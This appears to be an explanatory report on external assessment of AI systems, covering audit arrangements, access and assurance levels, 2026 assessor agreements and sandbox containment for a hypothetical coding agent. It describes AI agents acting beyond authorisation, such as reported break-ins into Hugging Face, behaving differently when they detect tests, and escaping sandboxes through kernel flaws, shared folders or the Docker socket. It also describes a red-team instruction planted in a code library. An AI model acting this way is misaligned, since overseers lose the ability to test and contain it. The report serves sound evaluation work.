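# Independent sandboxes, red-team exercises and audit logs for the external assessment of AI systems

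## What outside assessment is for, and three ways of doing it

In an external assessment, people who do not work for an AI system's developer examine the system or the developer's safety claims. The developer is the company that builds and controls the system. The assessor may be a government institute, a testing firm, a research group or a single academic. Assessors can run the system in an isolated test environment, have people attack it, or read the records of what it did in use.

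Outside assessment is needed because a developer knows far more about its system than anyone who must rely on it. The developer's staff ran the tests and saw which ones went badly, while a bank that wants to use the system sees only the product and whatever the developer chose to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Publishing more would only partly help, because some of the missing detail is legitimately secret and much of it takes an expert to interpret.

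The developer also assesses its own work and has a financial interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early so that a release stays on schedule, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about self-certification. This arrangement also hurts careful developers, because a less careful rival can make the same safety claim at lower cost and buyers have no good way to tell the two apart.

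Outside assessment can add assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated claim is true, given who produced the evidence and how. Brundage and colleagues report that testers from the British and American government institutes found safety problems before release, which the developers then dealt with. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a joint text from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate". Its main reason, a fair one, is that internal teams know their systems deeply and few outside organisations can yet do this work to a high standard. But internal teams also have a stake in the result,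 which outsiders usually do not, so much of the craft of external assessment is giving outsiders the knowledge they need while keeping them independent.

### A claim to check

Take an invented developer that sells a coding agent: a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and using a network, which carries out programming tasks with little supervision. The developer makes this claim:

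> While carrying out a customer's task, the agent never acts on any system that the customer has not authorised it to use.

The claim's terms need definitions before anyone can check it. "The agent" is the model together with its instructions, tools and permission settings, in the version that customers receive. A "system" is any computer, account, code repository or network service. The agent "acts on" a system if it reads, changes or runs anything there, or tries to, so a failed login counts. A customer "authorises" a system by naming it, or a class it belongs to, such as public documentation sites, in the task's instructions or settings before the agent acts on it. The customer must have the right to grant that access. "Never" applies even when a user or a malicious web page has tricked the agent.

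Put this way, the statement is a "verifiable claim" as defined in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and 58 co-authors. Such a claim could turn out to be false, and evidence and arguments can be used to judge how likely it is to be true. A single login attempt on an unlisted server would refute the claim, but no number of well-behaved runs can prove it. To support it, an assessor can honestly report only how hard they looked for violations, where they looked, and how much freedom they had.

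### Who counts as an outsider

Auditors usually sort assessments by the assessor's relation to the company. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three usual types. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product. In a second-party audit, the other side of a contract does so, or hires someone to do so, typically to check that the product meets the contract's terms. For example, a bank that buys the coding agent might send in its own security consultants. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the purpose carries out the assessment, usually against standards fixed in advance. The paper's examples are the US Food and Drug Administration examining a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and a non-profit organisation that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights consequences of its entry into Myanmar.

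Definitions of "third party" differ on cases like the Facebook example, in which the company being assessed hired the assessor. On the conventional scheme, that assessor is still a third party. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "first-party" for in-house assessors, "second-party" for contracted ones and "third-party" for independent ones. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) likewise requires that a third party have no contract with the developer. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), "second-party" covers another team in the same organisation, a related organisation or a customer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider an "external" auditor and keeps "third-party" for one whom the audited organisation did not hire.

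A commissioned assessor, meaning one whom the developer pays or admits to its system, is therefore a third party under the first of these schemes and a second party under some of the others. Because the label is an unreliable guide, Raji and colleagues sensibly recommend examining the arrangements themselves: who chose the assessor, who pays, who controls access, and who decides what is published. They cite HireVue, a maker of hiring software, which commissioned an audit from a consultancy. Publication went through the company, which led to conflicting accounts of the findings. Paid auditing has a worse record in finance, where Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as illustrations of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

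An assessor who refuses the developer's money still depends on the developer for access, and one who wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that evaluators relied on companies' goodwill for access, usually under confidential contracts. They also found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of work that used non-public information.

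Journalists, academics and campaigners who have neither a contract nor special access are freer. Many writers do not count this work as auditing, though *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) credits it with exposing flaws in deployed systems and forcing companies to fix them or face public scrutiny. In the coding-agent case, a researcher with an ordinary subscription could refute the claim by catching the agent on a neighbouring server, but could not say how often it happens to other customers.

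### Checking the developer's evidence, or gathering new evidence

Suppose the developer reports that it gave the agent 2,000 test tasks and saw no unauthorised action. An assessor can examine that evidence or test the claim without it.

Confirmatory assessment examines the developer's own evidence, and the Frontier Model Forum describes several forms of it. Suppose a developer claims that its agent never enters unauthorised machines, because it entered none in 2,000 tests. In replication, the assessor reruns those tests with the same prompts and scoring to see whether the result is the same. In a methodology review, the assessor checks whether the tests measure the right thing. If the test network contained only authorised machines, the agent could not have entered a forbidden one, so the result would not support the claim even if it replicated. In a holistic review, the assessor checks whether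 the evidence supports the conclusion, here whether "none in 2,000" justifies "never". The Forum acknowledges that these reviews have limits. Reviewers who only read documents see the intended design, which may differ from the one in operation, and a review of methods cannot catch mistakes that appear only when the tests run.

In an independent-method assessment, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses the tests and may try something the developer never thought of. For the coding agent, the assessor might place an unlisted server within reach, leave the server's password in a file the agent will read, and set a task that the agent could finish faster by using the server.

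An assessment needs both approaches, because an assessor who only confirms the developer's results takes over its blind spots, and one who only runs new tests learns little about whether the original 2,000 results were reported honestly. There are also no technical standards for new tests, so two assessors' results may be hard to compare. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors rerun a sample of the company's evaluations and also be free to set their own criteria. For a claim containing the word "never", new tests should get more of the effort, because one counterexample would disprove the claim however many results agree with it, and the developer has presumably already tested the cases it thought of.

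The Forum lists another function, supplementation, in which outsiders provide expertise or extra staff for a developer's internal tests. This can be useful, but the outsiders are not evaluating the developer's claim, and a company that reports "working with external experts" may mean only this.

### Three mechanisms

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an assessor can run a system and observe what it does under set conditions. The assessor decides which machines exist, which of them the agent may use and what the task is, and can repeat the run with one detail changed. Isolation matters for the coding agent because, if the claim is false, the test that shows this will involve the agent trying to access something forbidden, which should not belong to a third party. However, the assessor learns only how the system behaves under conditions that someone thought to build.

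A red-team exercise is a time-limited effort by people instructed to make the system fail in ways that an adversary would want or that would cause harm. The assessor learns what a determined person can make the system do. The practice comes from computer security. Brundage and colleagues describe testers in that field as searching for failures that no checklist anticipated and combining small weaknesses into large ones. A red-teamer might hide an instruction in a code library that the agent will download, telling the agent to copy files to an outside address. A single success disproves the claim being tested, while two weeks of failed attempts show only that these testers could not disprove it in that time.

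An audit log is a time-ordered record of what a system did and what was done to it, kept for later examination. An assessor can use it to learn what the system did in actual use, among customers whose networks and habits no test designer would have invented. The log also covers periods that tests do not. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks as a company changes the filters, tools or instructions around the same model. But a log contains only what its designers chose to record, and the developer usually keeps it.

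The proposals to use red-team exercises and audit logs for AI have a common origin in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then, dozens of AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The paper's ten recommendations include red-team exercises, third-party auditing and audit trails. Its audit trails are modelled on the flight recorders of commercial aircraft and can cover a system's design and testing as well as its use. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* does not recommend test sandboxes, and its closest recommendation concerns secure hardware.

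*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed the 2020 report for the journal *Science* and changed its treatment of red-teaming. The report had stressed the value of in-house red teams and of a professional community that shares lessons between companies. The summary adds that an independent third party could do the red-teaming, partly because cooperation between competitors raises antitrust problems. It also says that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences, a condition that applies to all three mechanisms.

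Governments and industry bodies also use the word "sandbox" for a supervised programme in which companies try out products, often called a regulatory sandbox or, where the purpose is testing, an assurance sandbox. One example is Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the AI Verify Foundation and the government agency IMDA launched on 7 July 2025. It followed a pilot that paired 17 companies using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants get guidance, an introduction to a tester, up to three months of technical testing and a case study or report at the end. The programme supplies no software environment for the tests and grants no regulatory approval, and it covers applications rather than the models underneath them. A company could complete the programme with the coding agent without anyone running the agent in isolation. From here on, "sandbox" alone means the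 technical kind.

### What the assessor has to guard against

The most ordinary danger is honest error. The developer's scoring script may have counted successful logins but ignored failed ones, so the 2,000 clean runs could contain forty failed attempts that nobody noticed. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals such faults, as well as results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. An error can also arise after the test if the company adds a tool to the product but keeps quoting the old result.

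In selective disclosure, everything the developer gives the assessor is true, but what it leaves out makes the picture misleading. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* observes that AI organisations by default have an incentive to report mainly or only good outcomes. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can happen without bad intent, when an audit examines a well-behaved flagship product but not an internal variant with wider permissions. For the coding agent, the developer might supply logs only from ten customers who never had a problem. The remedy is for the assessor to choose the sample, which requires knowing what systems and logs exist.

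Deliberate deception is harder to deal with. The developer could give the assessor an unusually cautious version of the agent, or delete lines from the log. Financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, and Brundage and colleagues apply this distinction to AI. They grade audits by the assurance they provide, and judged in January 2026 that the grades meant to address deliberate deception were not yet feasible. Most assessments of the coding agent would therefore depend in part on trusting the developer, and a careful assessor would identify those parts in the report.

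The last danger is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. The agent might leave the planted server alone because it looks planted, then use a real one a month later in a customer's network. The developer's own tests would mislead even an honest developer in the same way. Records of real use are valuable because they cover situations that nobody staged, but an assessor who waits for them learns of a failure only after it has affected someone.

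## Agreeing the claim, the access and the terms

Before anyone tests the coding agent, the developer and the assessor have to agree on what they are checking, what the assessor may see, how long the work will last, who pays for it and who may publish the result. These terms limit the conclusion as much as the tests do. An assessor with two days and a summary document cannot be as confident as one with two months and the configuration files. The two parties should settle the terms before any results exist, because a developer that has seen a bad early result has a reason to narrow any that are still open.

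### Making the claim testable

Even with its terms defined, the developer's claim about the coding agent cannot yet be tested because it does not specify the release, the test conditions or the observation that would count as a violation.

The release matters because "the version that customers receive" changes between March and June, and may differ between customers on the same day if large customers have their own permission settings. The assessor should record the model's identifier, the standing instructions, the list of tools and the permission settings. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when an underlying assumption no longer holds. For the coding agent, the finding would lapse if a tool were added or a filter rewritten.

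The parties also have to decide which safeguards are switched on. If the product includes a filter that blocks connections to unlisted addresses, tests with the filter on show what customers get, while tests with it off show what the model attempts without it and how heavily the claim depends on the filter. Assessors often want both. When Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit organisation that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model and what METR calls a "railfree" version. OpenAI (2026) warns that tests with lowered safeguards measure underlying capability and do not show how a model ordinarily behaves in public products. Assessors therefore need to record the configuration used for each finding.

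A failed login counts as a violation, but it is less clear how to classify a request that the product's own filter stops, because nothing has left the product. The developer will say the safeguard worked, while a critic will call it an attempted violation. Both readings are defensible, so it is sensible to count blocked attempts separately and publish the number. Other borderline cases also need a ruling, such as when an authorised website redirects the agent to an unlisted one, or when an installer fetches a component from an unlisted server without the agent asking for it.

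A testable version might read:

> In 3,000 runs of the 1 March release, with the settings that business customers receive, the agent sends no request to any system that is not on the task's written list. The assessor chooses the tasks. In 1,000 of them, a password, a shortcut or a hidden instruction gives the agent an opportunity to contact a system that is not on the list.

One unauthorised request refutes this statement if it is confirmed from network records rather than the agent's own account. The statement is much weaker than the developer's "never", and the report should print the two side by side so that nobody quotes a pass on the weaker one as proof of the stronger.

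A scope that is too narrow also causes problems, because the assessor may notice something in the first week that nobody planned for. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories use their own methods. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. For the coding agent, the assessor could reserve a third of the runs for tests it has not described in advance.

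### What the assessor can see, and for how long

Announcements often use the phrases "full access" and "deep access", but neither has a fixed meaning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with separate scales for access to the model, information about it, and time.

Access to the model has three grades. With black-box access, an assessor sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. With white-box access, the assessor can examine all the internal values and train the model further. Developers can also give assessors information such as the training data, the settings used in the product,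 their own test results and details of the safeguards. Assessors' time with a model before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

From the scales for the model and for information, the authors build three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information. They consider it enough for basic assurance, for instance on a minor update. An assessor of the coding agent could run tasks and watch the network, but would have to trust the developer about which version was running and what its own tests had found.
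- AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and suits a release with a significant jump in capability. The assessor could read the filter's rules and aim tests at the gaps, while still trusting that the documents match the product.
- AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, and suits cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The assessor could look inside the model for signs that it recognises a planted server as a test. Even here the assessor depends on the developer to hand over the right model and a complete set of documents.

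Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not define this in practical terms. Charnock and colleagues believe their access levels match three standards named in the Code: "best practice" for AL1, "the state of the art" for AL2 and "more innovative" processes for AL3. They expect these standards to change.

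Their scheme is for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. The coding-agent claim is about what a product does in customers' networks, and the filter's configuration and the logs of real use may be more useful for assessing that than the model's internals. An assessor who secures AL3 but forgets to ask for the logs could therefore miss the more useful evidence.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an assessor could use next-word probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and that someone who reviews several companies may accidentally pass knowledge between them. They suggest safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, reading rooms on the developer's premises and records of which files the assessor opened. Technical methods can also let an assessor test a model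 without either side revealing its secrets.

Assessors also need to maintain their own security. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

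### How much the conclusion takes on trust

An assessor with AL3 access could still reach a false conclusion if the developer handed over a different model from the one on sale. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade the conclusion itself, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that express how far an audit relies on what the company chose to provide.

Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors rely heavily on the company's information and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. In an AAL-1 report on the coding agent, they would cover the release tested and assume that the developer had described it truthfully. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. They might ask for every internal variant of the agent, and find out who can loosen its permissions and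 whether anybody reviews that decision. At AAL-3, auditors take even less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out deception large enough to matter. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception about the coding agent, an assessor would have to confirm, independently of the developer, that the tested agent is the one customers run, that the logs are complete and that no undisclosed variant is running elsewhere. Some tools for this exist on a small scale, but Charnock and colleagues report that privacy-preserving methods probably need to become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. On the organisational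 side, Brundage and colleagues say that auditors still need accreditation and a body to oversee them, and that the upper levels need funded trials. For now, an assessor of the coding agent could honestly claim only AAL-1, or AAL-2 with unusually good access.

### What developers have agreed to so far

Developers and assessors tried several quite different sets of terms in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In October Anthropic admitted a METR team as embedded assessors, who work inside the developer's organisation with access to its tools and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research groups, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements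 at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the agreements.

| Arrangement | Access and time | Control over publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Final and "railfree" versions, raw chain of thought, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI reviews and approves the post | METR |
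| Frontier Risk Report, February to March | Most capable internal models of four companies, raw chain of thought, non-public evidence; one month | Companies approve the non-public evidence but have no editorial control | METR |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal tools and staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; six people | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in fixed categories | Infobae |
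| Apollo at OpenAI, November | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI, November | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | thezvi |

The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol had the weakest publication terms. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its post only for confidential material, and METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information and, to its credit, METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Even if a company has never used such a veto, the public sees only the reports that were published, so it cannot tell how the company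 would treat a damaging one.

For the Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they did not control its conclusions. The published version states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing else that was important to those conclusions. Readers can therefore learn whether the missing passages would change the conclusions, even though they cannot see them. METR (2026) later said that the depth of access had let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

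METR had already tried out this kind of commentary on Anthropic's risk reports. In a March review, METR (2026) examined each of five redactions and accepted them all, but noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was merely commercially sensitive. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of another Anthropic report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. An assessor that can publish such a verdict has some freedom in practice, regardless of the contract's terms.

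Anthropic's October terms put more of that freedom in writing. On the lowest of three tiers, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity group, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors on the middle tier see more and can publish without prior approval. METR, the only assessor on the top tier, also has office space, company computers and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. This arrangement comes close to AAL-2 as Brundage and colleagues describe it, though the ban on architectural details excludes one subject.

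OpenAI's November agreements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz argues that short pilots with limited staff contact and no access to the company's internal chat do not keep that promise. METR will examine misaligned behaviour (behaviour contrary to the developer's intentions) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful outcomes. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The scope of a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has not yet been agreed.

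ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase and offers source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with engineers, depending on what each assessment needs. In OpenAI's defence, a pilot with a narrow question can produce a firmer answer than unrestricted access. But it cannot support a general claim that OpenAI follows its own safety policies, since, as Mowshowitz notes, none of the four assessments checks that.

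Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule that Apollo cannot publish what an employee says in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo calls this confirmation an "attestation", a term that has a different technical meaning in computer security. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

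Suppose an engineer at the coding agent's developer mentions that the team switched off the connection filter for three customers in May. The engineer may have misremembered, so it is fair to check the claim before publishing it. Under Apollo's rule, the assessor would look for the configuration records and could publish if they supported the engineer's account. But a developer that controls both the confirmation and the records can keep the fact out of the report. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and will choose which staff Apollo interviews. The interview rule seems acceptable to me only where the assessor can access the records without having to request each one.

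### The dispute over independence

An assessor with better terms may still not be free to use them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between assessors and AI companies, with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules. The most familiar conflicts are financial. Brundage and colleagues want assessors to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and urge a search for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

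METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford to refuse payment because it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. METR still depends on the companies for access, and few other assessors could raise similar funding.

Anthropic also names Accenture, a consultancy, as an evaluator. A consultancy that also earned money by installing the developer's models for clients would have a reason to protect the models' reputation, even if it assessed them for free. This conflict of interest may be larger than the one created by the assessment fee, so disclosure should cover all business between the two firms.

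Goodfire's role at OpenAI raises a similar doubt. Its researchers will study models' internals during training, and OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but helping a developer improve its product is a different job from checking the developer's claims.

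Small teams are another weakness. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI company. He points out that employee-level access gives them as much to read as an employee has, and that a team that must also design its own tests will leave something unreviewed. The summer's investigation of OpenAI supports his argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even if six people cannot vouch for a whole company, they can still refute a claim if they choose what to investigate.

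Assessors also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed them on pretexts. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, but that she had asked the company to remove her access to that inbox and reported the mistake at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company.

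OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described. It told NPR the violations were repeated and went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It also says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations and remains committed to embedded assessors.

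The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Its investigators examined the researchers' phones and found disappearing messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters.

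The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what information it accuses the three of mishandling, and outsiders cannot check their denials. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, and frightened staff make poor witnesses for an assessor even if every dismissal was justified. He wants companies to write clear rules for how employees may deal with auditors, which would protect the company's secrets as well as the employees.

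### Terms for the coding agent

For the coding agent, the contract might contain these terms:

1. The developer supplies the 1 March release in two configurations, one with the connection filter on and one with it off. It reports any change to the product within two working days.
2. The assessor receives the raw chain of thought, the filter's rules, all 2,000 of the developer's test records and a list of every variant in use. It picks 50 customers from the full customer list and, with their consent, reads the agent's logs.
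3. The work lasts eight weeks, and the assessor can extend it by two if the developer delivers anything late.
4. The developer pays a fixed fee to a third party before testing starts, and the assessor receives it whatever the result. The report states the fee and any other business between the two.
5. Any employee may speak to the assessor through a named channel, under a written list of subjects that are off limits. The developer will not penalise anyone for a conversation within those rules.
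6. The developer has five working days to confirm or dispute a statement from an interview. The assessor may publish a refusal to answer.
7. The developer has ten working days to correct factual errors and request redactions of customer data, legal advice or details that would help an attacker. It cannot block or delay publication. The assessor marks each redaction and states whether it affects the conclusion.

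A developer would probably object most to sharing customer logs and giving up a veto over publication. An assessor can concede some points and still do useful work, provided it reports what the developer refused and narrows its conclusion accordingly. Without the logs, for example, the assessor could report on 3,000 test runs but not on what the agent has done in customers' networks. If the assessor has no right to publish an unfavourable result, it should not let the developer advertise the work as independent.

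## Building a test environment that contains the system

The test plan gives the coding agent chances to break the rule, in some runs with its connection filter off. The sandbox therefore has to provide containment, meaning that nothing the agent does inside it can affect anything outside.

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations. A language model only produces text, so when that text contains a request to run a command, Inspect passes the command into the sandbox, collects the output and returns it to the model. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains that Inspect itself stays outside the sandbox, so the agent's code runs separately from the program that sets the tasks and records the answers. AISI has helped METR, Apollo Research and the US government's testing centre adopt the same sandbox software.

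Even when an assessor selects a sandbox, part of the evaluation still runs outside it. According to AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's manual, tools and scoring scripts run in the main evaluation program, and only the operations they explicitly send to the sandbox run there. If an assessor writes a tool that fetches web pages but forgets to make it send the request through the sandbox, the request leaves from the assessor's own computer and the sandbox's network rules do not apply. The built-in "local" sandbox option provides no isolation.

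### What each kind of isolation still shares

Containers, virtual machines and separate computers all limit how far the agent's code can spread, but they differ in what they share with their surroundings. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of an operating system, because code that takes over a kernel controls every program running on it.

| Option | What it still shares | What an escape would take |
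|---|---|---|
| Container | The host machine's kernel, and any folders or devices the builder connects | A flaw in the kernel or the container software, or a careless setting |
| Container with a substitute kernel, such as gVisor | The host machine, behind a second kernel that handles the agent's requests | A flaw in the substitute kernel, then a way into the host |
| Virtual machine | The physical machine and the hypervisor, the software that divides it up | A flaw in the hypervisor |
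| Separate computer | Any network, account or disk that someone connects to it | An open connection or a reused password |

*Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for METR's system for running Inspect evaluations, recommends the strict setting for every test that can run under it. This setting uses a substitute kernel or a small virtual machine and doesn't give the agent a graphics processor, so METR runs any part of a task that needs one in an ordinary container. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approvals.

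Stronger isolation can also slow the agent down. On METR's most locked-down type of virtual machine, with half a processor, a loop that started programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 where the machine did not have to record each start before continuing. Parallel work slows much less. Still, an agent that compiles software under such conditions could run out of time and look less capable, or better behaved, than it is.

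A builder can undo a sandbox's isolation by connecting it to the host for convenience. AISI describes how an agent that can write to a single shared folder might rewrite the sandbox's configuration file to give later runs more privileges. Inspect blocks writable shared folders unless the builder overrides this. Its checks do not cover containers that have special privileges over the host or can reach the control socket of Docker, the container software. AISI also warns against relying on a restricted user account inside the container, because a capable model may gain full control of the container.

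Whether to cut off the outside network is a separate decision from how to isolate the system from its host. A container with no network can still leak through the kernel it shares with the host. Running the system on a separate computer avoids the shared kernel, but doesn't protect people elsewhere if that computer has an open internet connection. Because the coding agent runs arbitrary code and its model may be good at finding flaws, a virtual machine with no outside network is a sensible default.

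### Closing the network and replacing what was on it

Egress is any data or network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The safe rule is to block all of it except to approved destinations.

Inspect's defaults show how easily this goes wrong. If the assessor supplies no configuration file for the containers, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. But the coding-agent test needs several machines, so the assessor has to write a file, and a custom file replaces the generated one completely, including the line that switched off the network. Docker's own default then gives the containers outbound internet access. The tasks would all still run, so nobody would notice the missing line from the results. A safe file for the coding agent might look like this:

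```yaml
services:
  default:               # the agent's commands run here
    image: agent-workspace:1.0
    init: true
    command: tail -f /dev/null
    networks: [task]
  package-mirror:        # local copies of approved packages
    image: package-mirror:1.0
    networks: [task]
  build-server:          # planted; not on the task's list
    image: build-server:1.0
    networks: [task]
networks:
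  task:
    internal: true       # delete this and the internet opens
```

The model normally runs on the developer's servers and Inspect calls it from outside the sandbox, so this sandbox needs no outside connection. If the product calls the model from inside the sandbox, the assessor has to open one connection to the model's interface. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which sets rules for outside testers of its models, permits that one connection by default and requires testers to keep the access keys outside the sandbox. A small relay there can add the key to each request.

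Tools that the model's provider runs on its own computers, such as web search, bypass the sandbox's network rules. METR advises assessors to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access.

If a task needs an outside site, METR's strict setting lets the person running the evaluation approve individual addresses, and the task cannot add any itself. But a public code repository accepts uploads as well as downloads, so approving its address to let the system fetch a tool may also let it publish one.

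Simulated services can replace most outside sites. The assessor can set up a local mirror of the packages a task needs, a private code repository, a copy of the documentation and, for runs with a planted opportunity, a server that is not on the task's list. The services' names should end in ".test", which is reserved for testing and which nobody can register on the public internet. The mirror should include every package that a task mentions.

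The assessor should create each password and key in the sandbox for this test alone, limit it to a simulated service and cancel it afterwards. The password left as bait for the agent should open only the planted server. The sandbox should also contain no staff accounts or internal names. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures, and inferred who was operating it.

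### The cost in realism

A closed sandbox can misrepresent how customers use the product, because their agents install obscure packages, read live documentation and use services that the sandbox does not imitate. If a library is missing from the sandbox's package mirror, the agent may give up before it would have broken the rule, and the claim will look better supported than it is. The agent may also notice that the environment is artificial.

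AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the case for allowing internet access during tests. Capable human attackers have the internet, so a test without it may understate how much a model could help them. But an open sandbox also puts people at risk who never agreed to take part. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

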